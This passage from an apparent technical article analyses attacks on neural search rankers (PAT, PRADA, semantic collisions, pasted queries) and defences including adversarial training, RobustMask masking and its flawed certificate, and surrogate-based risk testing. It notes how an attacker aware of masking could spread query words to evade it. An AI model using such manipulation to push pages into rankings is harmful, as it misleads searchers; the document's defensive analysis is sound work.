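Training the ranker on PAT triggers or on shifted vectors more than halved PRADA's success, but training on shifted vectors made the ranker more vulnerable to semantic collisions. Training on PAT triggers helped least against PAT itself, whose success fell only from 29.3% to 26.8%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 41 or 42 documents per attack, so that drop would be a single document. Training on shifted vectors also lowered the ranker's nDCG@10 from 71.0 to 66.8, a loss that users would notice more often than an attack.

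Retraining against fast-climbing pages worked better in Liu and colleagues' simulation, but under conditions that favoured the defence.

### Random masking

RobustMask, the defence the December 2025 paper is named after, hides most of each document from the ranker. It first trains the ranker on documents with randomly masked words, so the ranker learns to judge relevance from fragments. For each search, it makes many copies of each candidate document, masks a different random set of words in each copy, scores the copies and averages the scores (called smoothing). A short trigger affects the average only through copies that leave some of its words visible.

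For a document of T words, with k left visible and R changed by the attacker, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(T − R, k) / C(T, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. In a 60-word passage with three changed words, Δ is 97.6% if the ranker masks 30% of the words, 79.1% at 60% and 27.5% at 90%. Heavy masking therefore hides the attack from most copies.

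| Masked BERT ranker | Pasted query | Collisions | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% masked | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| 60% masked | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| 90% masked | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

Masking at 90% defends better than both kinds of adversarial training against all four attacks. The same method on BGE, a dense retriever, reduced every attack's success to zero. These figures mean little without the ranking quality at the same setting, because a ranker that ignored the documents would also resist every attack. The table of ranking quality covers only 30% and 60% masking, where the losses are small (MRR@10 on MS MARCO fell from 34.3 to 34.0 and 34.1). These scores also appear to come from the retrained ranker reading whole documents, not from averages over masked copies.

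Masking works less well further down the list. When the goal was the top 20, PAT succeeded 24.4% of the time against the undefended BERT ranker, and masking 90% of the words made no difference. The four attacks were also not designed with masking in mind, and an attacker who knew about it could spread query words through the whole document so that some always stayed visible.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. The experiments used 50, 100 or 200 masked copies per document. At 100 copies, reranking 1,000 candidates takes 100,000 runs of the model instead of 1,000. An operator could smooth only the top 50 or so candidates, but this would leave the rest of the list unprotected.

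### What the certificate guarantees

*RobustMask* also offers a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change to a limited number of words can lift a document into the top K. Copies in which the mask hides every changed word get the same score as before, so only the share Δ can raise the average. If β is the average score of the copies with visible changes, the smoothed score can rise by at most β × Δ. The top K is therefore safe if

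g(x_K) − g(x_K+1) ≥ β × Δ,

where g is the smoothed score and x_K and x_K+1 are the documents just inside and just outside the top K.

Suppose the tenth result scores 0.80 and the eleventh 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. With three changed words in 60 and 90% masking, Δ, the share of masked copies in which a changed word is still visible, is 0.275. Even if all of those copies got a perfect score, the eleventh document could reach only 0.775, so it can't pass the tenth. At 60% masking, Δ is 0.791 and the guarantee fails.

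The printed version of the bound is wrong, though. It multiplies β × Δ by 1/C(T, k), the probability of drawing one particular mask. Δ already accounts for the probability of the masks, so this counts it twice. In the example, C(60, 6) is about 50 million, which makes the bound so small that almost any gap between two documents would pass. The published algorithm uses this version, and also seems to estimate β from the document's original words, but a guarantee must hold for the worst words an attacker could choose.

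This error casts doubt on the main results of *RobustMask*, which reports certifying over 20% of top-ten candidates when up to 30% of a document's words are changed. When 18 of a document's 60 words are changed and 90% are masked, Δ is 0.895. For the certificate to hold for any choice of words, the tenth result would have to lead the eleventh by almost 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, which should be very rare. The error doesn't affect the attack tests, which don't depend on the certificate.

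Even a corrected certificate would cover only some attacks. It improves on CertDR, an earlier method, by allowing any replacement words. CertDR assumes the operator knows the attacker's list of synonyms, and it lowers MRR@10 from 34.3 to 31.9. But the certificate counts changes position by position in a text of fixed length. The experiments put triggers at the front and cut the same number of words from the end, which shifts all the remaining words. Nearly every position then counts as changed, so the certificate gives no guarantee against PAT or a pasted query.

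A valid certificate would also limit what honest edits can achieve. If no three-word change can bring the boot page into the top ten, adding three words that truthfully tell shoppers the boots are waterproof can't do it either.

### How an operator could test its own ranker

An operator can't test every copy an attacker might build. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose choosing a few surrogates that differ as much as possible in how closely they resemble the target. The operator creates attacks on each surrogate, tests them on the target, and uses a regression to estimate the overall risk.

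Cox and Bunzel propose measuring the similarity between two models with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The operator runs the same inputs through both models and records, for each model, how similar its internal responses are for every pair of inputs. CKA compares the two sets of similarities and gives a score from 0 to 1. Cox and Bunzel recommend using more than two surrogates, with at least one that scores high and one that scores low. Their example cut-offs are 0.55 and 0.35, because most pairs of image-recognition networks in earlier work scored between 0.32 and 0.57. They did not test the proposal experimentally.

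The general idea suits rankers, since nobody knows in advance which surrogate an attacker will use, but the same cut-offs don't apply. CKA may also be hard to compute for rankers of different types. Two cross-encoders can process the same query-document pairs, but a dense retriever encodes the query and document separately, and RankZephyr processes 20 documents at once. Top-ten overlap and RBO work for any pair of rankers because they need only the result lists.

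A single similarity score probably can't predict the risk from every attack. The Natural Questions ranker was a better surrogate than the 200-query copy for Brittle-BERT but a worse one for PAT, so a regression fitted to one attack could badly mispredict the risk from another.

Operators also have an advantage that Cox and Bunzel's method doesn't use, which is full access to their own ranker. A useful test could take 1,000 real pages from ranks 51 to 100 and prepare several versions of each:

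- one written with the ranker's own gradients
- one written on a copy trained from lists that an outsider could collect
- one written on a public ranker of the same type, and one on a different type
- one with the query pasted in
- one with an ordinary sentence of the same length, as a control

Comparing the copy with the public ranker would show whether preventing copying is worth the money. If pasting the query into the document works best, as it often did in the experiments, the operator should defend against that first.

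Every version should go through the whole system, including the spam filter, and the operator should count the pages that reach the top ten without being caught. Separate rates for ranking and detection aren't enough to work out that number. If 40% of the pages reach the top ten and the filter catches 50% of all the pages, the share that succeeds could be anything from zero to 40%, depending on how many of the top-ten pages the filter catches.
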